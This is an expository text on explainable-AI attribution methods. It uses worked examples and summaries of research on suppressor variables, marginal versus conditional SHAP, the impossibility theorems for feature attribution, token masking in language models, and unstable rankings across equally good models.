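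The weights alone can't show what role a variable plays. *Roles of Psychosocial Factors on the Association Between Online Social Networking Use* followed 4,237 adolescents and related changes in their use of social networks to changes in depressive symptoms. Adding conflict with mothers and lack of social confidence to the regression shrank the coefficient on social network use by about 25%, so the study classed both as mediators. Adding friendship quality, family support or support from friends made the coefficient larger, so it classed these as suppressors. But they could easily be mediators too. If heavier use brings more support from friends, and support reduces symptoms, then controlling for support removes that benefit from the coefficient and makes it larger. These variables are suppressors in Conger's sense, but unlike Horst's suppressors, they may well be related to the outcome.

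### A feature made only of noise

Let the target $y$ and a distractor $d$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example involving brain recordings. One channel, $x_1$, picks up the brain signal of interest, $y$, plus the heartbeat, and another, $x_2$, picks up only the heartbeat. Since $x_1 - x_2 = y$, the weights $(1, -1)$ predict the target perfectly. The weight on $x_2$ is as large as the weight on $x_1$, even though $x_2$ contains only noise.

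Half the variance of $x_1$ comes from $d$, so $x_1$ alone has an $R^2$ of 0.5. The $R^2$ of $x_2$ alone is 0, and together they reach 1. Averaging over the two orders of entry gives

$$\text{LMG}(x_1) = \frac{0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75, \qquad \text{LMG}(x_2) = \frac{0 + 0.5}{2} = 0.25.$$

The other measures from regression research disagree more than they did in the earlier example:

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
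|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ alone | 0.50 | 0 |
| $R^2$ added last | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Product measure | 1.00 | 0 |
| LMG and relative weights | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| PMVD | 0.67 | 0.33 |

PMVD gives the suppressor, $x_2$, even more credit than LMG does. PMVD guarantees zero credit only to predictors with zero weight, and $x_2$ has a large weight. The much-criticised product measure gives $x_2$ no credit, because it multiplies the weight by the predictor's correlation with the target, which is zero.

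Ablation also makes $x_2$ look important. If we set $x_2$ to its mean of 0 in the fixed model, the prediction becomes $y + d$, with a mean squared error of 1, the same as always predicting the average. If we drop $x_2$ and refit, the weight on $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.5 and $R^2$ falls to 0.5.

The weights also depend on details of the noise that have nothing to do with the target. Suppose the second channel picks up the distractor with some independent measurement noise of variance $v$. The best weights are then

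$$\left(\frac{1+v}{1+2v},\; \frac{-1}{1+2v}\right).$$

With $v = 1$ the weights are $(0.67, -0.33)$ instead of $(1, -1)$, although both features relate to the target as before. So a new dataset with a noisier second channel would shrink the second feature's attribution by a factor of three.

A suppressor can have a larger weight than an informative feature. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the irrelevant channel gets twice the weight of the informative channel. But this comparison depends on the units, because the irrelevant channel varies much less. In standardised units, the informative channel's weight is more than twice the irrelevant channel's.

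### From filter to pattern

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two vectors that people tend to confuse. The filter $w$ holds the weights that extract a signal from the data, $\hat{s} = w^\top x$. The pattern $a$ describes how strongly that signal appears in each feature. A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, so a weight may be large for either reason. The weights of a linear probe are a filter.

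To find the pattern, write the data as the extracted signal plus a remainder,

$$x = a\hat{s} + \varepsilon,$$

and require that the remainder be uncorrelated with the signal. Now multiply both sides by $\hat{s}$ and take the average over the data, with all variables centred at zero. The remainder drops out, which leaves

$$E[x\hat{s}] = a\,\text{Var}(\hat{s}).$$

Since $\hat{s} = x^\top w$, the left side equals $E[xx^\top]w = \Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data. Therefore

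$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\text{Var}(\hat{s})}.$$

In the example, the variance of $\hat{s}$ is 1, and

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The suppressor's entry is now zero. It stays at zero if the second channel becomes noisier, because the pattern depends on how each feature varies with the signal, not on how best to cancel the noise. For several signals, the formula becomes $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$, with one filter in each column of $W$.

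The conversion assumes that both the model and the relation between signal and data are linear. The remainder must be uncorrelated with the extracted signals, and if there are several signals, they must be linearly independent. The covariance matrix must be computed from the data being described. Most importantly, the model must have extracted the right signal. If some of the distractor remains in $\hat{s}$, channels that contain only the distractor will also appear in the pattern.

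Haufe and colleagues report that, in practice, filters often differ considerably between recordings of the same person in the same session, while patterns stay relatively stable. They also compared filters and patterns for five components of real scalp recordings of brain activity. A single electrical source in the brain could reproduce each pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The correlations for the filters were only 0.27 to 0.56, so the filters don't resemble what a brain source would produce at the scalp.

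The pattern is more stable, but for ordinary least squares it is proportional to each feature's covariance with the target, so we could learn the same thing by checking the features one at a time. The pattern can also be nonzero for a feature that the model ignores. Suppose we add a third feature $x_3 = y + e$ to the example, where $e$ is independent noise. The model gives $x_3$ a weight of zero because it already predicts $y$ perfectly from the other two features, but $x_3$ has the same pattern value as $x_1$.

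### Tests with known suppressors

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested attribution methods on images of 8 × 8 pixels, built so that the role of every pixel was known. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) The signal that separated the two classes appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. By the paper's definition, an important feature must be statistically dependent on the target, so any credit in the right half of the image was an error.

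They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets of 1,000 images each and scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets more credit than a randomly chosen other pixel (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two methods levelled off at around 0.6 even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. These were permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values, and LIME, which varies the input slightly and fits a small linear model to the outputs. SHAP, which computes Shapley values for a single prediction, did moderately well, and the pattern and three related methods came close to 1. Permutation importance gave the lower left corner, which held only signal, much less credit than the upper right, which held only the distractor.

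The pattern unsurprisingly scored best, because the benchmark defines importance as dependence on the target, which is what the pattern estimates in linear data. The poor performance of some popular methods by this standard is more informative. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much suppressors affect explanations in real applications.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) used algebra instead of simulation to work out how much importance each method assigns to a suppressor. Their problem has two features with correlated noise, and the second feature, the suppressor, is independent of the class. Gradients, permutation importance, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all assign the suppressor importance whenever the noise is correlated. The methods that assign it zero, such as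 the pattern, all use the data's correlations.

However, SHAP credits the suppressor even in the version that accounts for dependence between features. In the $x_1 = y + d$ example with normally distributed variables, an input with $y = 1$ and $d = 2$ has $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. The version of SHAP that treats the features as independent gives $x_1$ a credit of 3 and the suppressor, $x_2$, a credit of −2. The version that accounts for dependence gives them 1.25 and −0.25.

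Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues also list Shapley values of $R^2$ among the methods that pass, but they pass only when every subset's $R^2$ is computed from the full model's weights, a shortcut that reduces to the product measure. Refitting the model for each subset, as LMG requires, gives the suppressor credit (the 0.25 above).

### PatternLocal

The filter-to-pattern conversion needs a linear model, which rules out most neural networks. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it with a method called PatternLocal. To explain one prediction, the method does the following:

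1. Fit a linear approximation of the model around the input, for example with LIME. Its weights $w$ are a local filter.
2. Weight the training examples by how close they are to the input.
3. Compute how each feature varies with the approximation's output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$ over those examples.

With a ridge penalty $\lambda$ to steady the estimate, the credit is

$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda},$$

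where nearby examples count for more in the covariance and variance. The method uses the approximation's output instead of the true label because it should explain the model and not the task.

The paper includes a proof that PatternLocal gives a suppressor zero credit in a small nonlinear problem, but the proof assumes that the examples near the input have the same covariance as the whole dataset. This holds only if the neighbourhood is wide. In the $x_1 = y + d$ example with normally distributed data and a Gaussian neighbourhood of width $h$, the ratio of the suppressor's credit to that of $x_1$ is

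$$\frac{-1}{1 + h^2}.$$

A more local explanation removes less of the suppressor. The ratio is −0.1 at $h = 3$ and −0.5 at $h = 1$, and it approaches the original filter's −1 as the neighbourhood shrinks.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 synthetic images of 64 × 64 pixels for each version of the task. The classes differed in the shape, sign or position of small block figures, and the background was either independent noise or smoothed noise, which creates suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the nonlinear tasks, except when the figures could move and rotate on a smoothed background, where simple edge detectors did as well or better. In a separate experiment, the researchers gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. The explanations from all the other methods got worse, while PatternLocal's stayed about as good.

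On brain scans with artificial lesions, the results depended on which scores counted. The table gives each method's distance from the true lesions (the cost of moving its credit onto them, where lower is better) and the share of its credit that fell outside them:

| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
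| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Sobel edge filter | 0.137 | 95% | 0.276 | 100% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal is barely better than LIME and worse than integrated gradients. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the high-score comparison more realistic, since people tend to look only at the most important regions. PatternLocal has the smallest distance in that comparison, but it still puts 83% of its credit outside the lesions. Integrated gradients puts an average of 54% outside them, although that share varies greatly between scans.

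The researchers also tuned each method's settings against the true answers on a separate set of images. One of these settings was the width of the neighbourhood, which determines how much of the suppressor remains. Someone explaining a real model doesn't have the true answers. PatternLocal is promising for data with known suppressors, but these results don't show that it would work as well without the tuning.

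### Is credit to a suppressor a mistake?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that it is. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People use attributions to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to decide what to change in the world.
2. These uses assume that a feature with credit is statistically associated with the target.
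3. Popular methods give credit to suppressors, which have no such association.
4. So these methods are unreliable for these uses.

The algebra establishes the third premise, at least for linear models. The second premise holds for many discoveries and interventions. For example, if a model detects an illness by subtracting the effect of age from blood pressure, a doctor who sees that the attribution credits age might conclude that age is a risk factor, which would be a false positive.

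But the second premise is too strict as a general rule because, as *cc-Shapley* points out for interacting variables, features can be informative together without being informative alone. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and let the target be the sign of their product. Neither variable alone predicts the target, but together they determine it. Under the association rule, any credit to either would be a false positive.

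PatternLocal's tests include a task of this kind, in which each pixel of the two figures is independent of the class but the benchmark still counts those pixels as important. A rule that counts them as important but excludes suppressors would have to depend on how the data were generated, not only on each feature's association with the target.

The opposing argument is that an attribution should describe the model. Editing $x_2$ while leaving $x_1$ alone changes the output by exactly as much as editing $x_1$ would, so $x_2$ deserves credit. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that this kind of influence can be useful to know when debugging a model. But they object that correlated features can't vary independently in real data, so editing one at a time reveals little about how the model behaves in normal use.

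In this example, if the distractor increases by 1, both features increase by 1 and the output stays the same. Over the whole dataset, the model's predictions are uncorrelated with $x_2$. The model's use of $x_2$ in its calculation keeps its predictions from depending on the distractor.

Most of the dispute disappears once people say which question they want to answer:

| Question about $x_2$ | Answer | How to find out |
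|---|---|---|
| Does it predict the target alone? | No | Correlation with the target, or the pattern |
| Does the output change if we edit only $x_2$? | Yes, by −1 per unit | Weight, or ablation |
| Does the output change if the distractor changes? | No | Change both features together |
| Would a refitted model do worse without it? | Yes, $R^2$ falls from 1 to 0.5 | Refit without $x_2$ |

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues come close to this view themselves when they say that regulators, doctors and developers need different explanations. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs should keep $x_2$. A regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on gender needs to know more, because the weight could mean either that the model favours one gender or that it subtracts a gender difference from a biased test score, which would make its decisions fairer.

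The same ambiguity affects the search for shortcuts, which are features that predict the target in the training data for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a watermark on an image can get credit because it helps the model cancel noise, even if it says nothing about the class, and that attributions alone can't distinguish this from a shortcut. If the distractor vanishes from both $x_1$ and $x_2$, the model in the example still predicts perfectly, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut would get worse without it. But if only $x_2$ fails and $x_1$ still contains the distractor, the example model does no better than guessing the average.

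In a language model, ablating an attention head that pushes against the final answer likewise bears only on the second question in the table.

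## Input attributions when tokens or features are dependent

In the example $x_1 = y + d$, SHAP credited the suppressor with −2 or −0.25, depending on the version. The two versions differ in what they feed the model in place of a missing feature. Any method that scores the inputs of a single prediction requires some form of this choice, and it matters most when the inputs are correlated.

### How SHAP and integrated gradients work

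Like LMG, SHAP averages over orders, but it divides up the difference between a model's output for one input and its average output, rather than $R^2$. This requires a rule for $v(S)$, the output the model would give if it had only the features in the set $S$. With no features, $v$ is the average output. Each feature's credit is the change in $v$ when that feature is added, averaged over every order. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ sets to evaluate, so software usually samples some of them.

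Integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$, multiplies the distance that each feature moves by the model's average slope with respect to it along the line:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The attributions for $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ depend on the baseline. Along the straight path from the baseline $(0, 0)$, the slope with respect to each feature rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so each feature gets an attribution of 0.5. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, only $x_2$ changes, so it gets an attribution of 1 and $x_1$ gets 0.

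### What to put in place of an absent feature

The marginal version of SHAP draws the missing features at random from the data, without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\right].$$

The conditional version fills them in from the known features, using only values that occur together with them:

$$v(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

Suppose a model simply returns its first input, $f = x_1$. Let both features be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and take the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The two rules disagree about only one of the four sets:

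| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the conditional version uses the best guess for $x_1$, which is 0.8. So $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, while $x_2$ adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.6 and $x_2$ a credit of 0.4. The marginal credits are 1 and 0, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same credits whatever the correlation.

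The conditional version therefore gives 40% of the credit to a feature that the model never uses. In this example, the credit for $x_2$ is always half the correlation times $x_2$. If $x_2$ were −1, the credits would be 1.4 and −0.4, although the output would still be 1. If $x_2$ were 1 but the correlation in new data were 0.6, $x_2$ would get 0.3 without any change to the model.

Marginal values are instead sensitive to retraining. Suppose the correlation is 0.99 and a second training run produces $f = x_2$. The two models make nearly the same predictions, but the marginal credits switch from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. The conditional credits change only from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505.

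### The case for marginal values

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with conditional expectations but approximated these with marginal expectations, which are easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that marginal expectations are the right choice and that people should stop trying to improve the approximation.

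Their argument is causal. The inputs of a program cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world, so to find out what one input does, one should set it and leave the others alone. If a bank clerk types a different income into a loan program, the savings field doesn't change, even if income and savings are correlated among real applicants. So the missing features should follow the marginal rule, which keeps their usual distribution, including their correlations with each other, but doesn't let them depend on the features that were set.

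The same paper raises the unused-feature objection to conditional values, with an example much like $f = x_1$. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the problem in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't in the model, but it still got credit under conditional values, and the other features got less.

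Chen and colleagues think each version has its uses. For a rejected loan applicant, they recommend marginal values. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But this result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is its average, and setting the feature to its average changes the prediction by exactly that amount. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the rest.

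### The case for conditional values

The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on the model's output for impossible inputs, such as pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch raised the same objection to shuffling. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how much harm this does in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, using a problem with a known answer. They generated data with 20 features that normally agreed with each other. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers with little noise in the data, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often.

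The marginal method went wrong because splicing features from different cases created new outliers. But the test favoured conditional values, because Frye and colleagues had defined the distributions themselves and could sample from them directly, whereas researchers working with real data have to estimate them.

Their other experiment shows how marginal values can hide discrimination. They trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. Its predictions matched the original network's in 98.5% of cases, but the marginal value for sex dropped to zero. The conditional values for the two networks were similar. Janzing and colleagues could fairly reply that the zero is correct, since editing the sex field no longer affects the output, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the decisions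 track sex. Conditional values, however, can't distinguish a model that uses the sex field from one that infers sex from other features.

Frye and colleagues also show that if a model predicts the true probabilities, its conditional output for a set of features is what an ideal model trained on only those features would predict. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The Shapley values computed from these forests agreed with the conditional values of the single full model. Choosing between marginal and conditional values is therefore much like choosing between ablating and refitting. Marginal values describe how a fixed model uses its inputs, while conditional values describe what information the inputs carry, if the model is good.

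If the aim is to learn about the world, changing the model can be an alternative to using conditional values. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. But marginal values worked about as well with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

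*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. Other recent papers try to reduce the computation needed for conditional values. For example, *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) fills in missing features from the most similar cases in the data.

### A simulation with known rankings

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino measured how much correlation damages feature rankings. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version, while in the other the typical correlation between two features was only about 0.2, though some pairs were more strongly correlated. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting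 and a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which trace the average prediction as one feature varies. They repeated this 500 times.

Every method came close to the true ranking when the features were independent. When they were correlated, the rank correlation with the true ranking had a median typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

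The simulation shows that these rankings are a poor guide to what generated the data. It is weaker evidence about whether they describe the models well, because the "true" ranking came from the coefficients behind the data and not from the fitted models. If a random forest relies on a correlated stand-in for an important feature, a method that correctly reports this will score badly. A conditional method would also score lower for sharing credit among correlated features, even though it is designed to do so. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting scores for groups of related features, or testing directly how the output responds to changes in the inputs.

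### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general negative result for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear, in their sense, if each feature of a purely additive model gets the credit it would get alone. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties under mild conditions.

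Now suppose someone looks at a feature's credit and tries to infer how the output responds to small changes in that feature, for instance whether it rises or falls. Call the inference's worst success rate among rising models its sensitivity, and its worst success rate among falling models its specificity. The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. It holds for any set of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are.

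A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = |2x - 1|, \qquad g(x) = 1 - |2x - 1|.$$

At $x = 1$, $f$ is rising and $g$ is falling. But each has the same value at 0 and at 1, so completeness requires zero credit for both. More generally, one can give the credit any value by keeping a model fixed near the input and changing it elsewhere.

The theorem applies equally to independent features, so a perfect treatment of dependence wouldn't avoid it. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is uninformative about every network that people actually train, but Bilodeau and colleagues got discouraging results when they tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature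 at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

SHAP and integrated gradients do recover the behaviour of linear models, and the gradient reliably describes the effect of very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for conditional SHAP but leave it to future work. One can also query the model directly instead of using attributions. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of cases where the output is sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms.

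The theorem also concerns changes too small to reach the baseline. Researchers studying language models more often want to know what happens when a token is removed, and in an additive model the credit equals that effect exactly. But language models aren't additive, and some break the theorem's conditions in other ways. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changes abruptly along the path of integrated gradients, so the credits don't add up to the change in output. With 200 steps, the median discrepancy was 47% of that change, and fixing the choice of subnetworks reduced it to 17%. The theorem doesn't apply when the credits fail to add up, but that failure doesn't count in the method's favour. Still, masking tokens in order of their credit lowered the score faster than masking them in random order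 for 91% of the targets.

### Removing a token from a text

Words depend heavily on their neighbours. "Francisco" is a likely word after "San", and "not bad" means something that neither word means alone. Replacing tokens independently often produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. Deleting a token also moves all the later ones and can change how the text splits into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this in its tests by leaving the token in place and blocking the model's attention to it.

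Researchers haven't agreed on what should replace a masked token. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks the end of a text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artifacts. That seems too optimistic for most language models. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains, a diffusion language model learns by filling in masked tokens, so a mask represents missing information. Models that write from left to right aren't trained this way, and neither zeros nor padding tokens represent missing information for them.

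Another option is to swap in plausible words, which is closer to conditional SHAP. This avoids strange text, but the replacement after "San" will often be "Francisco" again, so the output will barely change even if the model relies on the word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tests attribution methods on six models, warns that deletion scores depend on whether one masks or replaces tokens and are comparable only when the procedure is identical.

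Even with a fixed procedure, credit can move between neighbouring words. Caraker and colleagues made ten copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, with slight random changes to the attention weights. "Not" and "bad" often swapped positions in the ranking from copy to copy, though the words were ranked by attention, not by SHAP.

### Generated tokens as inputs

The words that a language model has already generated create another dependence. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When it predicts "noir", the words "Le chien est" help a lot because they make an adjective likely. But "black" is the word in the prompt that explains the meaning of "noir".

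Holding the generated words fixed along the path of integrated gradients keeps them in the input but gives them no credit. In Nguyen's 120 questions, this also reordered the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.63, and nearly half of the top five tokens changed. Switching the target from the token's raw score to its probability or log-probability changed the ranking about as much, even though all three describe the same prediction.

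This matters for someone trying to find out why a summary contains a false statement. Even if most of the credit goes to the summary's preceding words, the source document may be responsible, because those words may come from it. They are mediators, like soil moisture in the rainfall example, so holding them fixed shows only what the document adds to the final word beyond them. To include the document's contribution to the earlier words, one has to score the whole passage.

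### The same fact in several places

Long prompts often contain the same information more than once. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for the model to answer correctly. Removing only one doesn't change the answer, so testing them separately gives each a score of zero. Shapley values split the credit equally between them.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this misleads people. In a benchmark of questions about long documents, about a fifth of the questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the place that the benchmark marked as the evidence. In financial reports it was over half. The researchers then gave four models six-page extracts that contained such copies, and covered either the marked place or every copy they knew of. For comparison, they also covered facts that seemed to occur only once. The table shows how many correct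 answers stayed correct:

| Model | Marked place covered | All copies covered | Single-occurrence fact covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

For roughly half of these answers, covering one place would wrongly suggest that the model didn't need the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area had much less effect. Each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. Some answers stayed correct even with all known copies covered, partly because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo. None of these tests can show which copy a model used.

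Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text-only model. This method removes random combinations of passages and fits a sparse linear model to the effects. When a fact had copies, the marked passage got about a third of the score it got without them, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. But the total changed little, as with the two regression weights. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage did when there was only one.

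*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* proposes to handle redundancy by crediting each part of a prompt only with the information that the other parts don't supply. This is the same idea as measuring how much $R^2$ a predictor adds when it enters a regression last, and it has the same drawback that two exact copies both get zero, however important the fact they contain. The experiments, on the small model GPT-2, don't show a clear advantage. When the researchers duplicated text, the new method split credit less than a perturbation method did but more than attention scores, and its rankings were the least stable of the three. In another test, it gave the same results as leaving out one part at a time.

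### Scoring larger units

When tokens depend too strongly on each other to be scored individually, one can score sentences or documents instead. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (2025) does this for crash reports of about 500 tokens. Exact Shapley values for that many tokens would require $2^{500}$ evaluations, and masking tokens one by one would ignore their dependence and change the meaning of the text. Sampling also adds noise, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so *llmSHAP* (2025) recommends averaging scores over repeated answers.

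Scoring groups also has a theoretical advantage. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) includes a proof that scores for single features can't represent certain very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can.

Grouping helps only if the dependent parts end up in the same group. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for whole retrieved documents, and acknowledges that its calculation unrealistically assumes the documents are independent. Documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. In Yuan and colleagues' masking test, nearly all the copied facts had a copy on a different page, so scoring by sentence or page would have put the copies in separate groups. Grouping by fact is more promising. When the researchers had a model search for copies, covering everything it found closed 78% of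 the gap between covering the marked place and covering all known copies.

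## Rankings that change between equally good models

As the example with two features correlated at 0.99 showed, retraining can move all the marginal SHAP credit from one feature to the other while the predictions hardly change. Each attribution is correct for the model it describes, but reporting either one as a fact about the features is misleading, because an equally good model would have produced the opposite ranking.

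Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for the set of models that perform about equally well on a task. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The set's size depends on how much extra error one tolerates.

### Why the set contains opposite rankings

Suppose two standardised features have equal effects on the target, so that the best linear model gives each a weight of 0.3. If we move an amount $\delta$ from one weight to the other, the mean squared error rises by

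$$2\delta^2(1-\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. At $\rho = 0.9$, weights of 0.4 and 0.2 add only 0.002 to the error, and so do weights of 0.2 and 0.4. (Raising both weights by 0.1 would add 0.038.) Anyone who tolerates an extra error of 0.002 therefore has to accept both models, and they rank the features in opposite orders. At $\rho = 0.99$, the same tolerance allows weights as lopsided as 0.62 and −0.02.

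Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument to extend this to models of any form. Suppose that swapping the two features leaves their joint distribution with the target unchanged. If a model gives them unequal credit, swapping its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ produces a new model with the same expected error but with the two credits swapped. So every model that favours $x_1$ has an equally good counterpart that favours $x_2$. This works for neural networks, boosted trees and most other models, because their form doesn't favour any particular column. If the training procedure also treats the columns alike and has some randomness, each ranking will come up half the time.

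### The impossibility theorem

Given such a pair of features, Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it places one feature above another whenever the model being explained gives that feature more credit.
- Stable: it is the same for every model in the set.
- Complete: it orders every pair of features, with no ties. (This is unrelated to SHAP's completeness.)

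To prove this, let $f$ be a model that gives more credit to $x_1$, and $g$ a model that gives more credit to $x_2$. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say $x_1$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $x_1$ first for $g$. But a faithful ranking for $g$ puts $x_2$ first, a contradiction. If the ranking puts $x_2$ first instead, the same argument applies to $f$.

With a proof this short, nearly everything depends on whether the premises are reasonable.

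### What the theorem assumes

The theorem needs two good models that disagree about the order of a pair. Caraker and colleagues present this as a consequence of correlation, but their symmetry argument never uses the correlation. Two independent features with equal effects also have mirror-image models. What correlation changes is how different the effects must be before the ranking settles down. In one of their simulations, the flip rate (how often retrained models disagree about the order of two features) depended on both:

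| Correlation | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.2 | By 0.5 | By 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

When features have equal effects, their order is random at every correlation, but when their effects differ, it becomes random only as the correlation rises. The exact thresholds are doubtful, though. When the researchers ran another sweep at a correlation of 0.9, with 20 models per setting, the order stopped changing between models once the effects differed by 0.2.

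Stability is the most demanding of the three properties because it requires exactly the same ranking for every model. In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues concede that this makes the impossibility trivial, since a constant ranking can't match models that rank the features differently. A weaker version would require the ranking to match most models. This wouldn't help with perfectly symmetric features, because any fixed order matches only half the models. But if 98% of models agree about a pair, a fixed order for that pair is nearly faithful, and the theorem gives no reason to worry about that pair.

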